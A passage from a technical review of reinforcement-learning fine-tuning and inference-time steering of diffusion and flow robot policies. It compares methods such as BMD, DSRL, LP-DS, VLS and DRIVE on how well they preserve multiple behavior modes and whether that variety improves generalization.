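The bonus must be large enough to offset the reward lost by taking the worse route. Suppose the left route around the post earns 1.0 per step and the right earns 0.9, there are two codes, and the classifier can tell the sides apart at every step. Sending one code each way lowers the average reward by 0.05 per step and adds a bonus of $\lambda\log2\approx0.69\lambda$. Keeping both routes is therefore optimal when $\lambda$ is above about 0.07, and always going left is optimal below that. It is never optimal for a code to take the right route only some of the time, because mutual information is a convex function of how the codes behave. With a KL penalty, the worse route instead becomes gradually rarer as the penalty weakens.

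Unlike a KL penalty, BMD also does not preserve how often the original policy chose each behavior. Codes are equally likely, so above the threshold the arm goes right half the time even if it did so in only a tenth of its earlier attempts. This can bring back a neglected backup route, but also a dangerous one. Suppose the arm originally swung toward the colleague in 2% of its attempts. Because the swing is easy to recognize, one of eight codes might come to produce only that swing, which would then appear in an eighth of all rollouts. A team that uses BMD has to make sure that the task reward penalizes such behavior heavily.

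### What the bonus saved and what it did not

The bonus can be added to the other methods as well. The steering policy then serves as a guide for exploration, while a residual policy or DPPO does the learning. The results on the three arm tasks, in the same format, were:

| | Reach (2) | Lift (2) | Avoid (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO with BMD | 2, 98% | 1, 99% | 9.7, 94% |
| Residual policy with BMD | 2, 99% | 2, 99% | 7.3, 99% |
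| DSRL with BMD | 2, 100% | 1.7, 88% | 10, 100% |

The clearest gain was in Lift, where the residual policy went from using one end of the peg to using both, with no real drop in success. It largely kept this ability when Longhini and colleagues later removed the steering policy and drew ordinary noise again, with mode-averaged success falling only from 0.99 to 0.94.

On Avoid, 1.5 to 7 times as many routes survived with the bonus as without it, but all three versions still lost at least half of the 20 routes that the original policy could do. Part of the reason may be that the numbers of codes considered for the arm tasks (4, 8 and 16) were all smaller than the number of routes (24). Once every code has its own recognizable route, the bonus is at its maximum and adds no reward for keeping the rest.

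DPPO with the bonus still collapsed in Lift, with an entropy of 0.06. The paper does not explain why. DPPO changes the generative policy itself, so training may have taught it to grip the same end whatever noise it received, leaving the steering policy nothing to choose between.

BMD's figures are worst on Franka Kitchen, with 2.3 of 24 sequences and a success rate of 82%, compared with 99% for DSRL alone. The 24 is misleading because the original policy never finished three chores and completed only three sequences of two. BMD extended all three to full sequences, although some runs lost one. The other methods all ended up with the same sequence: kettle, burner, light switch. BMD therefore kept most of the original policy's variety, but succeeded less often than DSRL alone.

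For ANYmal, DSRL with BMD kept 3.7 of the four goals at 97% success, while DSRL alone kept one. But the plain residual policy in the first table did just as well without any bonus. Residual policies had the most uneven results of any method, keeping nearly every mode on Reach and ANYmal but only one on each of the other tasks. They take little enough effort to try first, provided someone counts the modes afterwards.

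The bonus also cannot add skills that the frozen policy lacks. In the toy task with rotated goals, DSRL with BMD succeeded only a third of the time, while the residual policy with BMD reached all four goals under both rotations.

### Entropy, novelty and tuning

Longhini and colleagues tried two simpler bonuses with DSRL on ANYmal. One rewarded entropy, or randomness in the choice of noise. The other, random network distillation, rewarded novelty. It trains a network to predict the outputs of a fixed random network and rewards the prediction error, which is large in states the network has seldom seen. With either bonus, the policy succeeded 100% of the time but reached only one of the four goals, with a mode entropy of 0.00, the same as DSRL without a bonus.

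They report only these final numbers and don't explain them, but the form of the bonuses suggests an explanation. A robot can earn an entropy bonus by adding random movements on its way to a single goal. A novelty bonus shrinks as states become familiar, so the robot may visit all four goals early in training and then have no incentive to return to three of them. BMD's bonus lasts as long as different codes lead the robot to different places. The comparison covers only one task, and a larger bonus weight might have changed the result.

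BMD also needs careful tuning. In Lift, success fell as $\lambda$ grew, because the robot received more reward for recognizable behavior than for lifting the peg. Leaving out the first stage or the gradual lengthening of rollouts cut the number of reliable modes from 2 to 1.3. Freezing the classifier and the steering policy after the first stage reduced success to zero. Fine-tuning takes the robot into states the classifier was not trained on, and the classifier's predictions there are meaningless unless its training continues.

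The number of codes is hard to set without knowing the number of modes. In the toy task with the larger rotation, four codes preserved only three of the four goals, because the classifier treated small variations on one path as different behavior and two codes ended up at the same goal. With eight codes, the residual policy kept all four goals. DPPO did best with four codes, and with eight its success rate dropped to 64% and varied widely between runs. To discourage trivial distinctions, Longhini and colleagues add noise to the classifier's input states, and they also choose the amount of noise for each task.

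After training, an operator who keeps the steering policy can select a behavior by its code number. The numbering is arbitrary, however. Two ANYmal runs found the same four goals but assigned none of them to the same code, so someone has to watch the behavior each code produces and relabel the codes after every training run.

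## Steering a frozen policy through its noise and sampling

Fine-tuning can overwrite a policy's ability to take the route to the right of the post. Freezing the policy prevents this, because its weights stay the same and some noise inputs will still produce that route. But the arm may never take it, since the steering method can always select noise that sends the arm to the left.

### Letting reinforcement learning choose the noise

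Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL, the noise-steering method that collapsed in most of the mode counts above. A small steering network sees the observation and outputs a noise vector $w$. The frozen policy turns $w$ into an action chunk, and the robot earns a reward. To the learning algorithm the frozen policy is just part of the environment, so training needs neither its weights nor its probabilities. The more efficient version trains three networks together:

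1. An action critic learns from the robot's attempts how much reward tends to follow an action chunk.
2. A noise critic learns to predict the same score directly from the noise. Its training examples are ordinary noise samples, which the frozen policy turns into chunks for the action critic to score.
3. The steering network learns to output noise that the noise critic scores highly.

Many noise samples lead to nearly the same movement, and the two critics let one attempt provide information about all of them. On a simulated nut-fitting task, this version needed about half as many samples as a simpler one that has no action critic and trains its noise critic directly on the robot's attempts. Even the simpler version learned quickly on real robots. It raised an arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10 after about 40 attempts, and π0's success at switching on a toaster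 from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20 after 80.

Ordinary noise reaches all the regions of the noise space that lead to different ways of acting. The steering network outputs a Gaussian over that space, and the reward doesn't encourage the Gaussian to cover more than one of these regions. DSRL includes an entropy term that keeps some randomness, but its target entropy for simulated tasks is 0. For a Gaussian, that means a standard deviation of 0.24 in each dimension before any rescaling, compared with 1 for ordinary noise. A Gaussian that narrow can easily fit inside one region.

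A second problem is drift. The noise critic trains only on ordinary noise, so its scores for very large values are guesses, and the steering network moves toward whichever guess is highest. The frozen policy has not trained on such noise either. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore keep every number in $w$ within a fixed range, usually −1.5 to 1.5 in their simulated tasks. On a simulated running task where they used the 1.5 limit, Simsir and Oguz let the noise reach a magnitude of 100 and found that DSRL's noise grew and its performance fell.

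Limiting the size of the noise vector does not prevent collapse. A steering network that always outputs zero, the most probable noise vector, stays within any limit but gives only one action per observation. In the toy task with four equal goals, Simsir and Oguz kept the limit at 1.5, and DSRL still collapsed to one goal almost immediately.

Reach and Lift, the two tasks on which DSRL kept both modes, are weaker counterexamples than they appear. In Lift, Longhini and colleagues vary the peg's starting pose and pool the rollouts from all poses. The arm may grip one end from some poses and the other end from others, so the pooled rollouts could show both modes even if each pose has only one.

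### Adding a limited shift to the noise

Simsir and Oguz's own method, LP-DS, keeps drawing ordinary noise $\epsilon$ and adds a learned shift to it:

$$w=\epsilon+\Delta_\theta(o,\epsilon).$$

With a shift of zero, the policy behaves exactly as before. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw $\epsilon$, add the shift, run the frozen policy on the result and carry out the action chunk.
2. Update an action critic and a noise critic, as in DSRL.
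3. Adjust the shift network to increase the average of $Q(o,\epsilon+\Delta)-\alpha\,(\|\Delta\|^2-\delta)$, where $Q$ is the noise critic's score.
4. Replace the multiplier $\alpha$ with $\max\big(0,\ \alpha+\eta\,(\overline{\|\Delta\|^2}-\delta)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and the bar denotes an average.

The bound $\delta$ limits the average squared shift, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty on that shift. Training raises $\alpha$ when the average exceeds $\delta$, until the shifts shrink, and lowers it when the average is below $\delta$. The user therefore chooses how far the policy may move, whereas with an ordinary KL penalty the user chooses the weight $\beta$ and finds out afterwards how far the policy moved.

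The squared shift stands in for the reverse KL between the new noise and ordinary noise. A true KL bound on the noise would also bound the reverse KL between the new and old actions, because both kinds of noise pass through the same frozen policy. If every sample moves by the same vector, the KL is exactly $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2$. If the shift depends on the noise, there is a second term:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}J-\log|\det(I+J)|\big],$$

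where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the shift with respect to the noise. Simsir and Oguz assume that $J$ is small and drop this term. Unfortunately, it is the term that grows when the shift squeezes different noise samples together. In one dimension, shrinking the noise to a tenth of its width gives a KL of 1.81, but half the squared shift is only 0.41. Shrinking it to a single point gives an infinite KL, while the substitute stops at 0.5. The budget therefore restrains drift much better than it restrains narrowing.

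We can estimate how large a limit $\delta$ on the average squared shift in the noise would allow steering to eliminate a route. Suppose half of the noise sends the arm left of the post and half sends it right, with a flat border through the center of the noise space. Moving every right-hand sample just across the border takes an average squared shift of 0.5. Under a smaller limit, moving the samples nearest the border reduces the right-hand share the most. That share can fall from 50% to 22% at $\delta=0.05$, to 16% at $\delta=0.1$ and to 3% at $\delta=0.35$.

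Even these figures are optimistic, because the budget is an average over states. If one chunk in twenty determines which side the robot takes, a squared shift of 0.5 in that chunk adds only 0.025 to the average. A separate limit at known decision points would better preserve the variety of routes, but Simsir and Oguz did not test one.

### How large a shift keeps the modes

They varied $\delta$ on the toy task and on Avoiding, the D3IL obstacle task:

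| $\delta$ | Toy task with four goals | Avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Several goals, loosely aimed paths | Many routes |
| 0.05 | Several goals, more direct paths | Several routes, more direct |
| 0.1 | One goal | – |
| 0.3 | – | One narrow route |

The toy results roughly fit the arithmetic above. Sending all the noise to one of four equal zones requires a squared shift of 1. If the first of an attempt's 20 steps determines the goal, the squared shift averages 0.05 per step, and the observed collapse occurs between 0.05 and 0.1. All four goals give the same reward, so the larger budget allowed the collapse but the reward didn't require it.

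On Avoiding, larger values of $\delta$ also gave better final performance. The evidence on variety there consists of plotted trajectories after 50,000 steps, without a count of how many of the 24 routes remained.

Simsir and Oguz set $\delta$ to 0.35 on seven of their ten main benchmark tasks, 0.5 on one and 0.1 on two. LP-DS did better than DSRL and the other baselines on most of these tasks, and its return on a simulated walking task was about 25% above that of the best baseline. When they varied $\delta$ on four of the ten tasks, values above 0.1 generally worked best. The good benchmark scores came at looser settings than the 0.01 and 0.05 that kept several modes in the other experiments.

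The values of $\delta$ are not directly comparable, because the squared shift is summed over every number in the noise. An action in the toy task has two numbers, while a chunk of four RoboMimic actions has 28, so the same $\delta$ allows a smaller average shift per number on the benchmark. But erasing the right-hand route took a budget of 0.5 regardless of the number of dimensions, since the noise had to move in only one direction. A high-dimensional task may be safer at 0.35 than the toy task, but confirming this requires counting the modes.

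LP-DS also worked on a real Franka arm. Simsir and Oguz trained the shift in a simulated copy of each task and then transferred it to the arm. With the shift, the arm placed a cube successfully in 33 of 40 attempts, up from 18, across eight starting positions. It hung a mug by its handle in 17 of 20 attempts, up from 11, though chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. They did not count how many different ways the arm did either task.

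### Why action entropy can miss a lost route

On the pen-turning task, DPPO's action entropy stayed near that of the original policy, while the entropies of LP-DS and DSRL fell. But Longhini and colleagues found that DPPO kept only about 6 of the 24 routes on the obstacle task. Both findings could be true of the same policy.

Simsir and Oguz estimate entropy at many states and average the results, but few states in an attempt are forks. Suppose an attempt consists of 25 chunks and only one decides the side. If a policy with two equally likely routes loses one, its entropy falls by 0.69 at the fork but by less than 0.03 on average, which would hardly move the plotted curve.

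Small random variations affect the estimate far more, as in the earlier example of a slightly widened mode. DPPO trains with random noise at each denoising step, so its actions can stay spread out around a single route. The steering methods instead concentrate the starting noise, which can reduce the spread without removing a mode.

LP-DS kept higher action entropy than DSRL on the pen task, but that is weak evidence that it kept more ways of turning the pen. The goal counts from the toy task are better evidence.

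### Guiding the sampling with a score

DSRL and LP-DS both need a reward and many practice attempts. A preference can also act on the sampling directly while the robot runs. Guidance of this kind takes a score $R$ for the action chunk and adds its gradient at every step:

$$\hat v=v_\theta(a,t,o)+\lambda\,\nabla_a R(a).$$

The gradient pushes the unfinished chunk toward a higher score, while the frozen policy keeps pulling it toward learned movements. The strength $\lambda$ sets the balance. Methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

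In Inference-Time Policy Steering (ITPS), the score comes from a person, who clicks on a target or sketches a path. The score is higher the closer the planned movement is to the click or sketch. This suits someone who wants the arm to go left just this once, but a person must be present or write the scores in advance. *RoboPrompt* (2026) instead turns sparse human input into a rough draft of the movement and starts the denoising partway through. The step at which denoising starts determines how much the frozen policy can change the draft.

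Steering toward a sketch can fail if the sample has already settled on the other side of the post. The gradient from a right-hand path to a left-hand sketch points straight through the post, so a strong push late in sampling may leave the path between the two routes. A small push is enough to change the side if it comes early in sampling.

*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) gets the score from a dynamics model, a separate network that predicts what an action will lead to. Actions score well if the predicted outcome resembles the one the user wants. This method steered the robot successfully 70% of the time on average on simulated tasks from the CALVIN benchmark, with drawers, switches and similar objects. Du and Song also report that it can strengthen behaviors that the original policy rarely shows. The robot policy needs no further training, but the dynamics model has to be trained, and its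 mistakes can misdirect the guidance. *PPGuide* (2026) uses a predictor of success and failure instead of a dynamics model.

*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write the score. Given the instruction and 3D points on the relevant objects, the model divides the task into stages and writes a short differentiable program for each one. The robot then generates a batch of action chunks in parallel. Early in generation, a repulsive force keeps the chunks apart so that they do not all settle on the same mode. The score's gradient then improves each chunk, and high-scoring chunks replace low-scoring ones.

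On CALVIN, VLS succeeded 94% of the time with movable cubes and 87% with drawers, switches, buttons and doors. It beat DynaGuide and a version of ITPS with predefined scores, which failed on the cubes because their positions changed. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of tasks with moved objects and altered instructions, it raised the success rate of a frozen π0.5 from 24% to 37%. On a real arm, it raised the success rate from 0% to 40% when a mug the robot had never seen replaced a familiar banana. The method needs depth images and several extra models, and generating batches of chunks slows the robot down.

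The repulsive force preserves variety within a batch, but the robot carries out only one chunk from each batch. VLS copies chunks in proportion to $e^{R}$ at every denoising step, so small differences in score add up. If the left route scores 0.1 more than the right throughout ten steps, an even split becomes about 73/27 in a large batch. A reverse KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ gives the same split. Liu and colleagues measured success but did not count modes.

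Gradients cannot steer a policy toward some preferences, such as which of two cubes the robot should pick up first. Changing an action chunk slightly does not change that order, so a score for the order provides no gradient to follow. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* and instead edit an explicit diagram of the task's stages. Their method handles preferences about order, but only for a policy built around such a diagram.

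A related approach changes the network's internal activations instead of the noise. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records activations from up to ten successful and ten failed attempts at a task, trains linear classifiers to tell the two apart, and pushes the activations in the directions given by the classifiers' weights. This raised π0.5's average success on 15 altered tasks from 44% to 66%. The method needs a policy that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For some tasks, the push that helped was not the one the classifier suggested, and Lei and colleagues found the better direction by trial. *SteerAct* (2026) also adjusts the strength of such a push during an attempt.

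### Choosing among finished samples

The simplest option is to draw several action chunks, score them and carry out the best one. Any program or model that ranks chunks can do the scoring, even if it is not differentiable. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) draws five chunks from π0 and compares them with a path that a vision-language model plans at the start of the attempt. Each comparison takes less than a millisecond, so most of the added time comes from generating the extra chunks.

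*Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that selection only works if the policy already produces a suitable action. A movement with a probability of 2% appears among five samples less than 10% of the time, and making it appear 90% of the time takes 114 samples. The paper's method therefore also refines the candidates toward a goal. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' tests on two simulated tasks with π0, picking actions with a learned value function hardly improved success, while DSRL improved it greatly.

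Always taking the best sample also narrows behavior quickly. If both sides of the post are equally likely but every left-hand pass scores slightly higher, the arm goes right only when all five samples go right, which happens 3% of the time. A team that wants to keep both routes can instead set a minimum score and carry out the first sample that reaches it. This preserves the original proportions among acceptable movements. It also blocks a swing toward the colleague, as long as the score recognizes the swing from the first chunk.

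### What returns when the steering stops

Switching off any of these methods restores the original policy and its full range of behavior. PrefPI, by contrast, retrains the weights, so undoing it requires loading a saved copy of the old ones. Steering can stop between attempts, or even between chunks. If a steered arm fails on the left of the post, the next attempt can use ordinary noise, which sends the arm right half the time. LP-DS could also apply only part of its learned shift. Halving the shift would cut the squared distance to a quarter, but nobody has tested how well the policy would then perform.

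Removing the steering network also brings back the original faults. Longhini et al. note that DSRL then falls back to the original policy's performance. A rare swing toward the colleague remains in the policy's weights and can reappear if the steering module fails or someone disables it.

Steering can also do little if the original policy produces only a narrow range of behavior. For three of the ten Push-T networks described earlier, all 256 noise samples led to the same demonstrated chunk, so choosing different noise from the same range would not make those policies turn the block the other way. When Longhini and colleagues moved the four goals of their toy task halfway between the old ones, DSRL's success averaged 33%, compared with 100% for DPPO, which can change the policy's weights.

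Wagenmaker and colleagues likewise warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and they have no way to predict how far a given policy can improve. In their experiment on moving a can, however, DSRL did no better with a policy trained on demonstrations from operators of all skill levels than with one trained on a narrower set. The experiment measured success at a single task, which requires only one good way of moving the can.

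## Testing whether a narrower policy fails more often in unseen states

Additional behavior modes are supposed to help when something blocks the robot's usual route. We can calculate how much a second route helps, depending on whether the robot can retry or detect the obstacle.

### What a second route is worth

Suppose a box blocks one of the two routes past the post in 20% of episodes, each side equally often. A pass on an open route succeeds 95% of the time, and a pass on a blocked one always fails. An arm that only goes left runs into the box in 10% of episodes, so it succeeds in $0.9\times0.95=85.5\%$ of them. An arm that picks a side at random runs into the box just as often, so it has the same success rate. The second route therefore doesn't improve the success rate if the arm gets one attempt and cannot detect the box.

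The difference appears when a failure does no harm and the arm can start again:

| Policy | One attempt | With one retry |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 85.5% | 89.8% |
| Picks a side at random each time | 85.5% | 94.3% |
| Goes left, then right if that fails | 85.5% | 98.8% |
| Detects the box and takes an open route | 95.0% | 99.8% |

The left-only arm can never exceed a 90% success rate, however many retries it gets. The random arm recovers about half of what it could, because it often repeats its mistake. Switching sides after a failure recovers nearly all of it, without detecting the box.

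The second route also has to work reasonably well. In Zhang and colleagues' QR code task, the mode that matched noise brought back succeeded only 40% of the time. If the right-hand route succeeded that rarely, an arm that chose sides at random would do worse than one that always went left, even with a retry. To do better, the random arm would need a success rate above about 66% on the right. An arm that went right only after failing on the left would need just over 31%. A mediocre mode can therefore be worth keeping as a backup, but not as half of the arm's normal behavior.

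A retry also has to begin in front of the post. If the arm has stopped against a box on the left, nearly all demonstrations from that position continue left, so new noise alone will probably not send it to the other side.

### The argument for spare solutions

The usual source for this hypothesis is *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a forest with several paths. A person who has walked there remembers some of the longer paths as well as the shortest, whereas a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may learn only the shortest and fail when that path becomes unavailable.

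SMERL trains a policy from scratch with a code as an extra input. Like BMD, it gives the policy a bonus when a classifier can recognize the code from the robot's states. SMERL differs in giving the bonus only while the code's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that ordinary training achieved, so the policy gets no bonus for unusual ways of failing.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the set of all such near-optimal policies contains the best policy for any changed environment that meets two conditions:

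1. The best policy for the changed environment loses at most $\varepsilon$ in the original one.
2. That policy produces the same movements in both environments.

A box on the left of the post meets both conditions because the best response, going right, works almost as well without the box and produces the same motion either way. A slippery table fails the second condition because the same commands would move the arm differently. The proof guarantees that a suitable policy exists in the set, but the robot still has to find it.

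In the experiments, SMERL learned five codes for each of three simulated walking or running robots. The tests put an obstacle in the robot's way, briefly pushed one of its joints, or switched off some of its motors for a while. Each code ran for one episode in the changed environment, and the best one then ran for five more to produce the score. The fairest baseline is ordinary training with five codes, because it got the same number of trials. SMERL was at least as robust as this baseline for all three robots and all three kinds of change, though every method failed on most tasks when the changes were largest.

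A code's performance under normal conditions is a poor guide to whether to keep it as a backup. On one robot, the third code had the worst return without a push, −133 compared with −72 for the best code. Under a strong push, the third code had the best return, −284, and the code that had been best without a push fell to −670. These returns are noisy, since the third code did worse under a weaker push, but no code was best at every push strength.

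SMERL's results are good evidence that variety helps when a policy gets several trials and failures don't count. They don't show that a varied policy does better on its first attempt, and they come from policies trained from scratch, not policies that could have lost variety in fine-tuning.

### Switching routes in a blocked maze

*Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024) is closer to the blocked-post example, and it trains a diffusion policy. Its method, DDiffPG, groups successful trajectories into clusters and trains a separate value function for each, so that a shorter route cannot displace a longer one. Each cluster also gets its own code, which an operator or a program can use to select a route.

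The test used a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze with randomly placed obstacles that closed some of the paths. If the ant stayed in one place for ten steps, a small planner switched to another code. With this planner, the ant reached a goal in every test episode, taking an average of 162 of the 700 steps allowed. The best baselines, which had learned only one route in each of the ordinary mazes, succeeded half the time. In their failed episodes, the ant stood in front of the obstacle until the episode ended.

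This is the clearest demonstration that spare routes can help a robot succeed when its usual route is blocked. However, the experiment didn't separate the effect of having spare routes from the effect of the planner that switches between them. The planner would have been useless to the baselines, which had no other routes to switch to. But the paper doesn't report how DDiffPG's policy does without the planner, and the arithmetic for the post suggests that much of the gain depends on switching. The ant could also recover after hitting a wall, which an arm carrying a glass of water may not be able to do.

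### A walking robot with a locked joint

Longhini and colleagues ran one of the few such tests on fine-tuned generative policies. They compared DSRL with and without BMD's bonus on the four-legged ANYmal robot with its four goals. In one condition they added noise to the robot's observations, and in the other they immobilized the first joint of one leg.

| | Original policy | DSRL | DSRL with BMD |
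|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations: success | 32% | 100% | 96% |
| Noisy observations: goals reached reliably | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Locked joint: success | 5% | 98% | 69% |
| Locked joint: goals reached reliably | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The locked-joint test measures adaptation to a known fault, because both policies trained with the joint already locked. The collapsed policy succeeded far more often, but it had time during training to find a goal that the damaged robot could still reach. Its higher success rate is therefore little evidence against variety in unseen states.

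The policy with BMD scored low mainly because its codes were equally likely and one of them almost always failed. Its success rates for the four goals were 2%, 92%, 79% and 98%. Dropping the first goal would raise the average to about 90%, and an operator who always chose the last would match the collapsed policy's 98%. If the joint had locked only after training, a collapsed policy's result would have depended on which goal it had collapsed to, but nobody has tested this. More severe damage, such as locking the second joint, made the robot fall immediately, so no choice of goal could help.

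### Why reinforcement learning can generalize better than imitation

Reinforcement learning often removes modes from a policy's behavior, but in several studies it does better than imitation learning in unfamiliar conditions. We might expect the opposite if a smaller repertoire made a policy fragile.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training OpenVLA to put objects on plates and other receptacles in simulation. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter VLA that outputs actions as a series of discrete symbols, so it is not a diffusion or flow policy. One version imitated about 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, the point at which more demonstrations stopped helping. The other practiced with PPO. The PPO version did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables. It had no real advantage when only textures or image noise changed, and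 its largest advantage was in what the paper calls execution: new object positions, new starting poses for the arm, and objects that moved during an attempt.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison and added a penalty for departing from the imitation policy:

| Training | Familiar conditions | New positions and movement | New objects and wording | New appearance | Average over new conditions |
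|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| PPO with a KL penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 77% |

An imitation policy trained on only 2,000 demonstrations, with training stopped early, beat the published imitation policy. This narrowed the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning in new conditions from about 20 points to 15. Part of the original gap may have come from training the imitation policy for too long.

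The penalty is a forward KL, computed in the states the new policy visits. It fell to zero after 300,000 steps. Keeping it at full strength throughout still gave 75% success in new conditions, so staying close to the original policy did little harm to generalization here. A weak penalty gave only 52% success, worse than no penalty at all. This result is hard to explain and may be chance, since most settings had only one or two training runs.

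None of these comparisons includes a count of modes, but Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the finished policy to have many. During training, the PPO policy's attempts covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the imitation policy's, which stayed near the planner's paths. The PPO policy also learned to recover from failed grasps, which probably never appeared in the demonstrations. An arm that misses an object in many ways during practice can learn to correct itself, even if it later always approaches from the same side. Ren and colleagues' DPPO policy fits this explanation, because it withstood disturbances after training had pushed it toward one route.

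Robustness can depend on both the range of states a policy visits in training and the range of behaviors it retains afterwards. If a policy generalizes better after reinforcement learning, the improvement may come from the training states alone.

The advantage of reinforcement learning isn't universal either. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a large policy trained by imitation on many tasks and then by reinforcement learning in one simulator. The second stage raised success under unfamiliar conditions in that simulator by only 0.4 points and changed results on other benchmarks by less than a point. Perhaps the imitation data were already so broad that reinforcement learning could add little.

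### Fewer behaviors overall, more varied successes

*Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to link variety with generalization. It first tracked how ordinary reinforcement learning changed π0 and π0.5 on pick-and-place tasks in the ManiSkill3 simulator. Success rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5. As training went on, behavior became more alike across all rollouts but more varied among the successful ones.

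To compare two rollouts, they take the VLA's internal summary of the camera image and instruction at each decision, which turns a rollout into a sequence of vectors. A method called the global alignment kernel then scores how well the two sequences match when either may pause while the other advances:

$$G(t,u)=\kappa(z_t,z'_u)\,\big[G(t-1,u)+G(t,u-1)+G(t-1,u-1)\big].$$

Here $\kappa$ is the similarity of two single vectors, and $G(t,u)$ sums over all the ways to align the first $t$ steps of one rollout with the first $u$ steps of the other. Dividing by each rollout's score against itself puts the result between 0 and 1. Because steps can be aligned in different ways, a slow left pass and a fast left pass can count as nearly the same behavior, which is useful for comparing routes.

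Another measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ rollouts succeeds. For a starting state with success probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^K$. The fine-tuned π0 scored much higher at small $K$, but the imitation policy caught up as $K$ grew, because it could already do the tasks from most starting states, though it rarely succeeded on a given attempt.

Coverage@K measures how much of the imitation policy's successful behavior a policy reproduces in $K$ rollouts. The reference set is the imitation policy's successes in 256 rollouts from the same start. Again, the fine-tuned policy scored higher at small $K$ and needed far fewer rollouts to reach the imitation policy's coverage.

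Li and colleagues interpret this as access to a broader range of solutions, but a higher success rate alone can raise coverage at small $K$. If there are four equally common ways to succeed, a policy that succeeds 41% of the time finds 58% of them on average in eight rollouts. One that succeeds 75% of the time finds 81%, although its successes are no more varied. If the second policy lost one of the four ways but still succeeded 75% of the time, it would find 67%, which is still more than the first. Coverage at a large $K$, or at an equal number of successes, would be a better test for lost modes.

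### A bonus for unusual successes

Their method, DRIVE, rewards variety among successes directly. It trains with PPO and adds these steps:

1. Run eight rollouts from the same starting state with the same instruction.
2. For each rollout, compute one minus its average similarity to the other seven.
3. Rescale these scores among the successful rollouts, so that the least distinctive gets 0 and the most distinctive gets 1. Failed rollouts get 0.
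4. Multiply the score by a small weight $\alpha$, usually 0.05 or 0.1, discount it for the length of the rollout, and add it to the reward at the end.

DRIVE needs neither a list of modes nor BMD's codes and classifier. Suppose all eight attempts to pass the post succeed, six on the left and two on the right, and that similarity is 0.9 between two passes on the same side and 0.5 between two on opposite sides. Before rescaling, the left passes score 0.21 and the right passes 0.44, so the right passes get the whole bonus, which pushes the split toward balance. At four and four, all passes score the same and none gets a bonus.

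With $\alpha=0.1$ and a reward of 1 for success, though, the bonus can offset a gap in success rate of at most about 0.1. If the right-hand route succeeds much less often than the left, the policy will still stop taking it. Once all eight rollouts go left, the bonus can only reward differences among left passes.

Li and colleagues also present a theorem that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It relies on a standard result about potential-based rewards, which reward a robot for moving between states according to a fixed score for each state. In tasks that end, that result requires every final state to have the same score, normally zero. In DRIVE the final score is the diversity score, which supplies the entire bonus, so the theorem doesn't apply. This is useful in practice, because a bonus that could never change which policy is best would provide no lasting incentive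 to learn two routes rather than one.

### How much DRIVE improved generalization

The main tests covered three groups of simulated tasks: LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes of the LIBERO benchmark, the ManiSkill3 tasks, and two tasks for a two-armed robot from RoboTwin 2.0. "Familiar" conditions in the table are the kinds of variation used in fine-tuning, and "new" ones use values or types of variation that the team held back:

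| Method | π0, familiar | π0, new | π0.5, familiar | π0.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 36.6% | 29.2% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.6% | 48.1% | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| More noise in sampling | – | – | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Looser upper limit on PPO updates | – | – | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| KL penalty | – | – | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| DRIVE | 69.3% | 53.4% | 88.2% | 73.1% |

In new conditions, DRIVE beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.3 points on π0 and 2.0 points on π0.5. More than half of the gain on π0 came from the two RoboTwin tasks, where success rose from 62.1% to 71.4%. Across the four LIBERO-Plus suites, the average gain was 2.0 points.

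The comparison on π0.5 is more useful for choosing a penalty. A KL penalty toward the imitation policy gave 71.4%, practically the same as no penalty. Loosening PPO's upper limit, which lets the probability of rare actions rise faster, came within half a point of DRIVE without measuring similarity. The table gives no spread across training runs, and success in new conditions also varied between checkpoints, so differences of one or two points may depend on which run or checkpoint a team tests.

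DRIVE made successful rollouts less alike late in training, as intended. When Li and colleagues also gave the bonus to failed rollouts, success in familiar conditions ended up lower, which supports giving it only to successful ones.

Policies trained in a simulated copy of a real two-armed robot were tested on pressing a bell and a stapler. In new conditions, the policy trained with DRIVE succeeded in 88 of 120 trials, and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 77. If we pool the trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 400 trials per policy.

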